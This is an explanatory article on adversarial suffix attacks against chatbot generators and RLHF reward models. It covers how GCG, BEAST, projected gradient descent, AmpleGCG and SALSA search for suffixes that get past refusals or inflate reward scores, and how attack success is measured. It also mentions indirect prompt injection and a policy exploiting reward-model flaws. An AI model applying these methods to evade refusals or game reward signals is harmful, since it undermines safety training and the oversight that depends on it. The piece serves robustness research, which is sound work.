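# Adversarial suffix attacks on reward models and text generators: testing, metrics and how far the results carry over

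## Reward models, generators and adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, found by automated search and usually gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker appends to other text to change what a language model does with it. Researchers have studied these suffixes on generators and reward models. A generator, such as the model behind a chatbot, writes text in answer to a prompt. Developers train generators to refuse certain requests, and a suffix on the prompt can stop them from refusing. A reward model scores responses. Developers use the scores to train generators and to pick the best of several answers, so a suffix that raises the score of a bad response also harms the training or selection that relies on that score.

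Most work on suffixes measures robustness. Ordinary benchmarks measure how a model performs on typical inputs, while an optimised suffix gives an estimate of how it performs on inputs chosen to make it fail. The estimate is a lower bound on the model's weakness, since a better search might find a worse failure.

### Tokens, embeddings and next-token probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by a table of weights gives the embedding, so an attacker can compute a gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes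 as the vector changes slightly. But a search over text has to end on actual tokens, and no real token lies between two others, whereas a pixel in an image can become slightly darker. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, attributed the poor record of earlier automatic attacks largely to this difficulty in searching over tokens.

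The model's layers turn the embeddings into one hidden state per position, a vector that carries information about that token and the tokens before it. An output layer converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability that token xₙ₊₁ follows x₁ to xₙ is written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ). The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. If a generator gives each of ten successive tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.35. The generator writes by drawing a token from the distribution, adding it to the text and repeating, so an early token affects the probabilities of all later ones.

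Chatbot software wraps a user's message in a template before the model receives it, with markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's turn and the start of the assistant's turn. In the setting that Zou and colleagues studied, the attacker can write only in the user's turn, and the markers that open the assistant's turn still come after the suffix.

### How developers build and use a reward model

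Reward models in their present form come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for goals that people find hard to write down as a rule. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learned to predict the log odds that a given summary was the better one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used that prediction as the reward.

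To build a reward model, developers usually start from a trained language model and replace the output layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with a linear layer that returns one number. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin did this with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). The reward model takes the prompt and response together as input. In the standard design, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes, the new layer computes the score from the hidden state at the last position.

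The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt x, one that the human judge chose (y⁺) and one that the judge rejected (y⁻). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, links the scores r to the judge's choice:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training then minimises the pairwise loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

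loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 3-point increase from a suffix has to be compared with something, such as the usual gap between chosen and rejected responses. The loss also applies only to responses in the training pairs. These are unlikely to include an answer that ends in twenty stray tokens, and the formula does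 not determine what score such an answer should get.

Two variants are used for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. An outcome reward model estimates, at each token, the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Its training labels are placed at the boundaries between steps and are commonly "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect".

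In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the generator's weights. In one of Lambert's examples, four responses to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system returns the first. A suffix that raised the last response's score from 0.2 to 0.8 would make the system return that response instead, without improving the answer. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring responses. RLHF made up nearly all of this late stage of training in early 2023. Lambert now places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the learned score, but RLHF still dominates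 the part that deals with human preferences.

### What an adversarial suffix is, and what it is not

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacked prompt as P + α, where P is the original prompt, α is the adversarial suffix, and + joins the two token sequences end to end. Against a reward model, the attacker leaves the prompt x unchanged and appends α to the response y, giving y + α. In both cases the original text stays intact, and a search picks the tokens of α to optimize a numerical objective. An attacker may search for a new α for each input or for one universal suffix that works on many.

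| Form of attack | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Suffix | P + α |
| Prefix | α + P |
| Infix, or insertion | P₁ + α + P₂, where P₁ + P₂ = P |
| Infusion | single adversarial tokens scattered through P |
| Edit | P with some of its own tokens changed |
| Synthetic response | a new text, with no original underneath |

Suffixes are a special case of insertions, and insertions of infusions. Kumar and colleagues propose a defence that deletes possible adversarial tokens and passes what remains to a safety filter. The number of shortened prompts it has to check roughly indicates how many options each form gives an attacker. For an attacked prompt of 100 tokens, at most 20 of them adversarial, it has to check about 20 shortened prompts to rule out a suffix, about 2,000 to rule out one insertion and more than 10²⁰ to rule out an infusion. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that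 used infusion.

The position of the adversarial tokens also affects the results. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. They ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search over tokens, once to produce suffixes and once to produce prefixes. Suffixes succeeded more often on Mistral (94% against 71%), and prefixes did on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%). The gaps on the other three models were 8 points or less, which could be chance with only 100 requests. Eddoubi and colleagues also moved the finished tokens to the opposite end of the prompt and counted a success in either position, which can only raise the success rate or leave it unchanged. When the tokens were tested on the model they had been optimised for, this raised the prefix success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, but the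 other gains were between 0 and 9 points.

Defences are also sensitive to position. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained spam classifiers on examples with adversarial suffixes. The larger classifiers kept most of the resulting protection when the adversarial block was placed 90% of the way through the text. When it was placed at the front, no size of model was reliably protected, though Howe and colleagues ran that test only once. A model that withstands suffixes may therefore still fail against the same kind of block elsewhere in the text.

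Edits inside a text change existing tokens. In *HotFlip* (2017), for example, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues altered letters in news stories. Such edits can destroy the original meaning, while appending a string does not pose the same risk. The difference matters for defence. Tamber and colleagues found that training scoring models against token swaps did not reliably protect them against inserted sentences.

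Tamber and colleagues cite Adv-RM, a method that trains a generator to write poor, unusual responses that a reward model nonetheless scores highly. The generator writes each response from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with, and the test is whether the reward model overrates a bad text. A suffix experiment can compare the score of the same response before and after the attack.

Hand-written jailbreaks are prompts that a person devises to get past a generator's refusals, often by setting up a fictional scenario or telling the model to begin its answer by agreeing. They differ from adversarial suffixes in how they are produced, but not necessarily in position, since a hand-written phrase may also come at the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues describe hand-written jailbreaks as products of human ingenuity and considerable manual effort, whereas they produce their own suffixes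 with an optimisation loop.

### A long output or a single number

To attack a generator, the attacker adds the suffix to the prompt, seeking a particular kind of answer that may run to hundreds of tokens and does not yet exist. Zou and colleagues considered maximising the probability of one complete target answer, but rejected the idea because many different answers would serve equally well and because such a target fits only one request. Their search instead raises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request, expecting the rest to follow. Because the search optimises only the opening, somebody still has to examine the finished text to see whether it is what the attacker wants.

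An attack on a reward model adds the suffix to a completed response. One pass through the model gives the score the attacker wants to raise, so the search can optimize that score directly. In the standard design, the model also computes the score from the position just after the suffix. Tamber and colleagues argue for studying scoring models partly because failure is easier to define for them than for generators. A generator can produce an effectively unlimited range of undesirable outputs, whereas a reward model has plainly failed if a rejected response scores above the chosen one after the attack.

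Howe and colleagues worked mainly on classifiers for a similar reason. They replaced a language model's output layer with one that assigns a label, and counted an attack as successful if the model mislabelled a text it had previously labelled correctly. On their one generative task, they needed another model to decide whether the answer complied. Reward models are built much like these classifiers, so results on the classifiers are useful evidence about reward models. But a reward model's scale has no fixed boundary like the one between a classifier's labels.

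### Attackers and their access

The person attacking a generator may be its user, who wants an answer the developer has trained the model not to give. The attacker may also be a third party who plants text in a web page or document that the model later processes. Howe and colleagues mention this second case, known as indirect prompt injection, in which the user neither takes part nor notices.

Tamber and colleagues treat the policy in RLHF as the adversary, because training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text that scores highly for bad reasons. There is often no outside attacker, and the policy needs no intention to cheat. People also attack related scoring models on purpose, for example by writing passages that a search system will rank too high.

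Attacks also differ in the access they need. White-box attacks such as GCG use the model's weights or gradients, while black-box attacks use only its outputs. Howe and colleagues ran GCG alongside BEAST, a black-box attack that builds a suffix token by token, keeping the candidates that do best against the target. Their simplest black-box attack tries random tokens until something works or the budget runs out. More access does not guarantee a more efficient attack. Against a reward model without special defences, Tamber and colleagues needed 94 edits on average with gradient-guided swaps and 49 with swaps that a separate language model proposed, which required no gradients.

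Under this classification, the policy in RLHF is a black-box attacker, because its updates depend on the scores of its responses and not on the reward model's gradients. A GCG attack on a reward model requires more access, since it uses those gradients. It can show that an undeserved high score exists, but not whether training would ever lead to it.

### From HotFlip to GCG

Gradient-guided token swaps are older than today's chatbots. Ebrahimi and colleagues released HotFlip in December 2017 and published it in 2018, mainly targeting a classifier of news stories. In one example, changing a single letter switched the label of a story about Soweto's centenary from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95%). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that one backward pass, which computes the gradients, gives an estimate for every possible swap, whereas exact values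 would take a forward pass for each. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues extended the approach to universal adversarial triggers, fixed phrases that work on many inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) reports that these triggers caused targeted errors in sentiment classifiers and made reading-comprehension models give predictions the attacker chose. In 2020 AutoPrompt used a similar search to compose prompts. Automatic attacks on chat models remained unreliable until July 2023, when Zou and colleagues released GCG, which extends AutoPrompt by considering swaps at every position in the suffix at each step instead of choosing one position in advance.

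## How an optimised suffix is found

GCG and the attacks that followed it need an objective, a number that the search can compute for any candidate suffix and then try to improve. Let x be the prompt, α the suffix, y a finished response, and t₁…t_H the tokens of the opening that an attacker wants a generator to write. The objectives for the two kinds of model are then:

Generator: minimise L(α) = −log p(t₁…t_H | x + α)

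Reward model: maximise r(x, y + α), or minimise (r(x, y + α) − c)² for a chosen value c

The probability of the opening is a product of token probabilities, so L is a sum with one term per token. L falls to 0 when the opening is certain. Zou and colleagues chose an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. If the target were only a word of agreement, a suffix that replaced the request with one for a joke would lower the loss just as well.

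For reward models, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses the first form, maximising the average score that a process reward model gives a batch of flawed solutions to mathematics problems. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) adapts GCG with the squared-error form, which can lower a score to c as well as raise it. For classifiers, Howe and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy between the predicted label and the label the attacker wants, which is the generator's loss with a label in place of the opening.

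### Why plain gradient descent fails

All these objectives have gradients, but gradient descent, which repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the input, is poorly suited to choosing discrete tokens. One step on a one-hot vector might leave 0.97 in the original token's place and small amounts in several others. Rounding that vector to the nearest token gives back the original. After many steps, the rounded result may be a new token, but its loss can differ greatly from the loss of the vector before rounding.

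Trying every suffix is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Even one step of the search would take about 640,000 runs of the model if it tested every possible single-token substitution.

### GCG step by step

GCG uses the gradient to decide which changes to test. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the model on the current text and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector in each slot of the suffix. The gradient contains one number per token, which estimates the effect of swapping that token in.
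2. For each slot, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative numbers.
3. Draw B candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix in which one random slot now holds a random token from that slot's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

For a reward model, the loss is the negative of the score. Zou and colleagues used 20 slots, k = 256 and B = 512, so the shortlists contained 5,120 swaps and each round tested at most a tenth of them. Over 500 rounds, that is 256,000 tests. The best candidate in a round may be worse than the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one round to the next. The attack therefore returns the suffix with the lowest loss in the whole run.

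A toy case shows why GCG needs both the shortlist and the exact test. Suppose a scorer reads a single slot, and each of the four tokens in its vocabulary has a single number e as its embedding. The score is s(e) = 3e − 1.5e², so its slope is 3 − 3e. The slot currently holds token a, whose embedding is 0, so the slope there is 3. The estimated change in score from a swap is this slope multiplied by the change in e.

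| Token | Embedding | Predicted gain from a | True gain from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| c | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| d | −1 | −3 | −4.5 |

A shortlist of two contains c and b. Exact evaluation gives c a score of 0 and b a score of 1.5, so the search moves to b, the best token in the vocabulary. A search that relied on the gradient alone would have moved to c and gained nothing, because the slope is accurate only close to a, and c is far enough away that the curve has come back down.

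With a shortlist of one, however, the search would evaluate only c exactly and would miss b. The shortlist saves work, here by avoiding a test of d, but it can also exclude the best candidate. A longer shortlist reduces that risk, but a fixed number of tests then covers a smaller share of it. GCG also changes only one token at a time, so it can miss an improvement that requires two changes at once.

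The choice of slots to search made a large difference. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, which tests swaps in only one slot per round. Both methods ran the same number of tests per round, and the task was to make a model produce an exact string, with the optimised tokens as the entire prompt. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%.

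### Searches that need no gradient

The simplest alternative is the random-token baseline. Howe and colleagues drew ten tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, ran the model on the attacked text, and replaced all ten with a fresh draw if the attack failed. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, but repetition still raises the chance of success. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 draws succeed at least once about 63% of the time. To show that its search method helps, an optimised attack should therefore beat random tokens at the same search budget.

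*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, the other gradient-free attack that Howe and colleagues ran. BEAST builds the suffix from left to right with a beam search, which keeps several partial suffixes at once. It first samples k tokens from the target model's prediction of what follows the prompt, and these begin the k partial suffixes. At each later step, it samples k next tokens for each partial suffix, scores all k² extensions with the objective, and keeps the best k. When the suffix reaches its full length, the attack returns the best candidate found during the search. Unlike GCG, BEAST cannot change an earlier token.

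Because the tokens come from the model's own predictions, the suffix tends to be more readable than GCG's. The search is also small, scoring about 1,200 candidates in total with the 25 tokens and k = 7 that Howe and colleagues used. Their targets were classifiers, which do not predict text, so they sampled the tokens from a separate small language model. An attack on a reward model would need a separate language model for the same reason.

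Sadasivan and colleagues report that BEAST is 25 to 65 times as fast as gradient-based attacks. On Vicuna-7B it reached a success rate of 89% within a minute per prompt, while their gradient-based baseline took over an hour to reach 70%. That baseline was a different method from GCG, one that also optimises for readable text. In a separate test on an earlier version of Vicuna-7B and different hardware, GCG reached 83% in 60 seconds, so BEAST's speed advantage over GCG may be much smaller.

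A larger k makes the attack slower but more likely to succeed. Sadasivan and colleagues reached a 66% success rate in 10 seconds with a small k and 98% in 2.65 minutes with a larger one.

### Continuous relaxations

The GCG figure of 83% comes from *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024). They returned to ordinary gradient descent and tried to control the rounding problem. Their attack lets each slot hold a mixture of tokens during the search, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings.

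In the toy case without b in the vocabulary, a mixture of half a and half c still has an embedding of 1 and a score of 1.5. But a and c each score 0, so the gain disappears when the search has to choose one of them. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) call this loss the "projection gap" in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles the gap in three stages. After each gradient step, it moves the weights to the nearest valid mixture, which sets many of them to zero. It then pushes the mixture towards a single token by limiting its Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0.5 for an even mixture of two tokens and 0 for a single token. Finally, the attack takes the token with the largest weight in each slot, computes the loss of that real text, and keeps the best text found so far. In one run that Geisler and colleagues plotted,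 the first two stages reduced the candidates for each slot from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

On Vicuna-7B, PGD succeeded on 87% of prompts in 60 seconds, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, an earlier relaxation method. PGD ran 28.2 iterations per second and GCG ran 0.3, but each GCG iteration tests hundreds of candidates while a PGD iteration tests one. The PGD times are averages over 25 prompts attacked in parallel. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD is up to ten times faster overall.

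Their evidence for the Gini limit is weaker. Adding the limit lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01, and they credit most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of mixture. Even with the limit, PGD sometimes took many iterations to find a better real text. They conclude that effective real prompts are much harder to find than effective mixtures.

GBDA and the Soft-GCG attack of Cakar and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, a formula that adds random noise to a slot's token scores and converts them to weights. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. Soft-GCG starts with a high temperature, so that many tokens contribute, and lowers it until nearly all the weight falls on one. The resulting suffix can be used directly or as a starting point for GCG. Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG runs 33 times as fast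 as GCG and has a higher success rate.

Earlier relaxations may have performed poorly partly because of their settings. Zou and colleagues measured a 4% success rate for GBDA on individual requests to Vicuna-7B. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 configurations and found a rate ten times as high on a model of the same size.

*Reward Under Attack* applies relaxation to process reward models in two stages. The first optimises free embedding vectors that need not match any token. A single vector of this kind was enough to raise the scores of a batch of flawed solutions substantially on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The second stage uses mixtures and subtracts a penalty, λΩ, from the average score:

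Ω = −Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢᵥ log pᵢᵥ

Here pᵢᵥ is the weight of token v in slot i. The penalty is zero when each slot holds a single token, and the search gradually changes λ to force the mixtures towards single tokens. After this stage, one real token raised the average score on the same model only from 0.24 to 0.29. An attack with free vectors can reveal a weakness in the model, but it does not show that any text would trigger it.

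### Models trained to produce suffixes

All these methods start a new search for each new target, though a long GCG run tests many more suffixes than the one it returns. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) kept every candidate that GCG had tested and tried them all. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least one candidate worked for 77% of the requests, while the suffix with the lowest loss worked for 20%. Some of that gain comes from making many more attempts, but the result also shows that GCG discards suffixes that work.

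Liao and Sun collected such suffixes for 318 requests, kept the successful ones, and used them to fine-tune a language model to write a suffix for a given request. The model, AmpleGCG, produces 200 suffixes for a request in about 4 seconds. For 99 of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least one of 200 sampled suffixes worked. Sampling for all 100 requests took 6 minutes, while separate GCG searches took 122 hours and succeeded on one.

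That comparison exaggerates the difference. It compares 200 attempts with one and leaves out the GCG runs that supplied the training data. Liao and Sun also picked 56 of the 100 requests from those on which separate searches had already failed, even with every candidate kept, so the separate searches could succeed on at most 44%.

In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) generate suffixes without using the request as input. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found for three small models. This network learns to compress each suffix into a short list of numbers and rebuild the suffix from that list. Feeding random numbers into the half that does the rebuilding produces new suffixes, which an attacker can add to any request. Each one takes 0.04 seconds to produce, compared with 3.46 seconds for a later version of AmpleGCG.

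An inequality supports the method. Let J(s) be the probability that suffix s works on a randomly drawn request. The average J of the generated suffixes differs from the average J of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two suffix distributions. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If it were 0.1, the averages could differ by at most 10 percentage points.

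The inequality is correct but gives little assurance here. The training distribution consists of 1,686 exact strings, so a sampler that mostly produces new strings is at a distance close to 1 from it, and at that distance the inequality allows almost any success rate. Support for SALSA has to come from testing its suffixes. Rajput and colleagues offer the argument only as an intuition.

| Method | Access to the target | Main cost |
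|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Outputs | One run of the model per attempt |
| GCG | Weights, to compute gradients | Hundreds of runs per round |
| BEAST | Next-token probabilities, or a classifier's output | k² runs for each token added |
| PGD and Soft-GCG | Weights, to compute gradients | Many gradient steps, each cheaper than a GCG round |
| AmpleGCG and SALSA | Outputs, once trained | Earlier GCG searches on other models or requests, and training |

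### When the opening is the wrong target

A reward model's score is the very thing the attacker wants to change, but the opening of a generator's response is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. Optimising for that opening can mislead the search in two ways.

The loss can be low even when the model is unlikely to start with the target opening, because each term is calculated with the earlier tokens of the opening already in place. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99, for a loss of 3.1. A second suffix gives all ten a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 3.6. GCG keeps the first suffix, although the model would start with some other word 95% of the time, possibly a refusal. Liao and Sun found that in failed suffixes with a low loss, the first token's share of the loss was much higher than that of later tokens.

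The model may also begin as asked and then decline. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a suffix that gave the desired opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. They call the fixed opening an inconsistent objective, meaning that making that opening more likely need not make the attack more successful. Even a search that optimised this objective perfectly could therefore fail, making the model look more robust than it is.

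Their replacement scores whole answers. At each round the model writes several answers to the attacked prompt, and a judge, another model, gives each one a reward between 0 and 1 according to how far it meets the attacker's goal. The search then maximises the expected reward:

maximise E[R(y)], where the answer y comes from p(y | x + α)

If the reward is an accurate probability of success, this expectation is the attack's overall chance of success. The difficulty is that the answers are random samples, and no gradient passes through the act of sampling. REINFORCE, an established formula from reinforcement learning, estimates the gradient from the samples themselves:

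gradient of E[R(y)] ∝ Σᵢ (R(yᵢ) − bᵢ) × gradient of log p(yᵢ | x + α)

The baseline bᵢ is the average reward of the other samples. If three answers receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0 and a weight of 1, and the other two each have a baseline of 0.5 and a weight of −0.5. The search therefore makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If the only sample is the fixed opening, with a reward of 1 and no baseline, the formula reduces to the old objective.

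Few answers earn a reward at the start, and the judge's rewards are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the search has little to guide it. Geisler and colleagues therefore kept the fixed opening as one of the samples and added the most likely successful answer once the search produced one. They also had the judge score shortened versions of the answers.

With this objective, GCG's success rate on 200 requests rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. PGD's rate rose less on the same two models, from 57% to 69% and from 17% to 22%. In the GCG runs, the same judge supplied the rewards and counted the successes, so some of the gain could come from answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. The PGD runs used one judge during the search and another for the final count, and PGD still improved on all five models tested.

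Geisler and colleagues also tested how swaps are proposed separately from how they are chosen, again on Llama 3 8B. Random swaps did worse than gradient-guided ones, so the gradient does help. But random swaps chosen with the new objective beat standard GCG by a large margin, and the old objective's gradient was good enough for proposing swaps when the new objective was used to choose among them. In those runs, evaluating the candidates exactly mattered more than how they were shortlisted. Geisler and colleagues suspect this is because GCG tests 512 varied candidates per round. If so, a search that tests fewer candidates may depend more on its gradient.

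### One suffix per input or one for many

Any of these objectives can serve a per-input attack or a universal one. To find a universal suffix, the search minimises the sum of the losses over a set of training inputs:

minimise L₁(α) + L₂(α) + … + L_m(α)

The universal version of GCG adds up the gradients from the prompts in each round to build the shortlists, then adds up the losses to choose among the candidates. Zou and colleagues scaled down large gradients before summing them so that no single prompt could dominate. They also began with one prompt and added the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set.

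Researchers must test a universal suffix on inputs that were not used in the search, because it may work only on the inputs used to find it. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. *Reward Under Attack* uses the same design, with eight solutions to problems from one year's mathematics competition for the search and eight from the next year's for the test. Howe and colleagues chose per-input attacks because they wanted a strong attack on each text. These attacks need no held-out set, but every new text requires another search.

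Zou and colleagues found that a single universal suffix succeeded on 84% of held-out requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, while separate searches for each request succeeded on only 56%. In principle, a per-input attack should succeed at least as often as a universal one, because its search could also find the universal suffix. Liao and Sun saw almost no difference on 30 randomly chosen requests to the same model, with 20% for separate searches and 23% for a universal suffix.

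Zou and colleagues used two different sets of requests, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 28 points. More likely, many of the separate searches missed suffixes that would have worked. With a single request, the search may be able to lower the loss on one opening without affecting the refusal behind it, which is harder when one suffix has to work on 25 requests. If the searches did miss working suffixes, the 56% depends as much on the search as on the model.

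## What counts as a successful attack and how robustness is measured

Researchers usually report an attack's result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets a stated criterion. Two teams can run the same search on the same model and publish very different rates if they count different outcomes, test different prompts or stop the search at different points.

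### Criteria for reward models

Three outcomes can count as success against a reward model. In the table, x is a prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses to it, y is whichever response the attacker starts from, and y* is a reference answer to x, such as a correct solution.

| Criterion | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Preference flip | r(x, y⁻ + α) > r(x, y⁺) |
| Reference win | r(x, y + α) > r(x, y*) |
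| Any rise | r(x, y + α) > r(x, y) |

Suppose the chosen response scores 2, the reference 0.5 and the rejected response −1, and a suffix raises the rejected response's score to 0.8. The attack counts as a rise and a reference win, but not as a preference flip, because the chosen response still scores higher. In best-of-n selection, the suffix would change the outcome if the reference were the only competitor, but not if the chosen response were also a candidate.

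Tamber and colleagues use the preference flip to judge attacks that edit a response. Their prompts come from RewardBench 2, which supplies one chosen and three rejected responses per prompt, and they attack each rejected response separately. An attack succeeds only if it closes the whole gap between the rejected response's score and the chosen one's, so ASR depends partly on how wide the gaps were before the attack. A benchmark of easy pairs with wide gaps will produce a lower ASR than one of close pairs, even if the attack moves the scores equally far on both.

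How hard a reference win is to achieve depends on the reference, since a weak answer is easy to beat. The criterion suits best-of-n selection, where the attacked response has to outscore the best of the other n − 1 candidates. The best of those candidates tends to score higher as n grows, so a suffix that succeeds when n is 4 may fail when n is 64.

The "any rise" criterion is the easiest to meet. Tamber and colleagues use it when they insert a random, unrelated sentence into the chosen response. The insertion is very unlikely to improve the response, so they treat any increase in the score as an error. The criterion is much less useful for optimised suffixes. If only one random suffix in a hundred raised the score slightly, a search that tested 512 would still have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. A study that uses this criterion for optimised suffixes should also report the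 size of the rise relative to the usual gap between chosen and rejected responses.

All three criteria depend on the assumption that the attack has not improved the text. This is safe for gibberish, but a readable suffix could correct a mistake in the response, and a higher score would then be right. Tamber and colleagues raise a similar concern about single-word swaps proposed by a language model. Many of the replacement words fit the context, so a small increase in score may not be a failure.

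### Criteria for generators

Under the strictest text-matching test for a generator, an attack succeeds if the output starts with the target string that the search optimised for. A program can check this exactly, but a generator may start with the target string and then refuse, or comply fully in different words.

A looser test searches the output for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, note that Zou and colleagues and several studies of defences used this test. It wrongly counts garbled or irrelevant text as a success and a complete answer that begins with an apology as a failure.

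Most recent studies have a judge model decide whether the generator complied. The practice owes much to three benchmarks from 2024:

- HarmBench has 200 requests in its standard text set. Its judge is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, which its developers trained to reproduce GPT-4's classifications.
- JailbreakBench has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories. Kim and colleagues describe its judge as Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a dissertation by one of the benchmark's developers, reports results with Llama-3-70B as the judge.
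- StrongREJECT supplies harmful questions and a method for grading the responses. Howe and colleagues followed it in having GPT-4o decide whether the generator had answered the question.

Judges also get different instructions. One may be told to check whether the generator answered the question, and another whether the output is harmful. A vague answer with no usable detail could count as a successful attack under the first instruction but not the second, so ASRs from judges are comparable only if the instructions match.

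### How far a phrase test and a judge diverge

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same GCG attacks with a phrase test and with GPT-4o as a judge. They call the phrase test "prefix-based", but it checks for refusal phrases, not for the target string. They used harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, and coding requests that GPT-4o wrote. They attacked each request ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

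| Model and requests | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | not reported | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, coding | not reported | 12.3% |

The gap between the two tests ranges from 17 to 31 points depending on the model and the type of request, so subtracting a constant from one figure doesn't give the other. On Llama-3.2-1B, coding requests look 12 points more vulnerable than AdvBench requests under the phrase test and 23 points more under the judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, which set looks more vulnerable depends on the test, though both differences are small enough to be noise.

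The choice of test also affects conclusions about attacks. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to explore more widely. Against Llama-3.2-1B on AdvBench, the variant had a success rate of 73.6% under the phrase test, compared with 68.7% for ordinary GCG, but the success rate measured by the judge hardly changed. The apparent 5-point gain under the phrase test is also no larger than the standard deviation of the original result.

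The phrase column has no figure for GPT-OSS-20B because the phrase test does not work on it. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that text rarely contains stock refusal phrases, so the test would count nearly every output as a successful attack. Any list of phrases reflects how particular models refuse, and it can stop working when developers change the style of their models' outputs.

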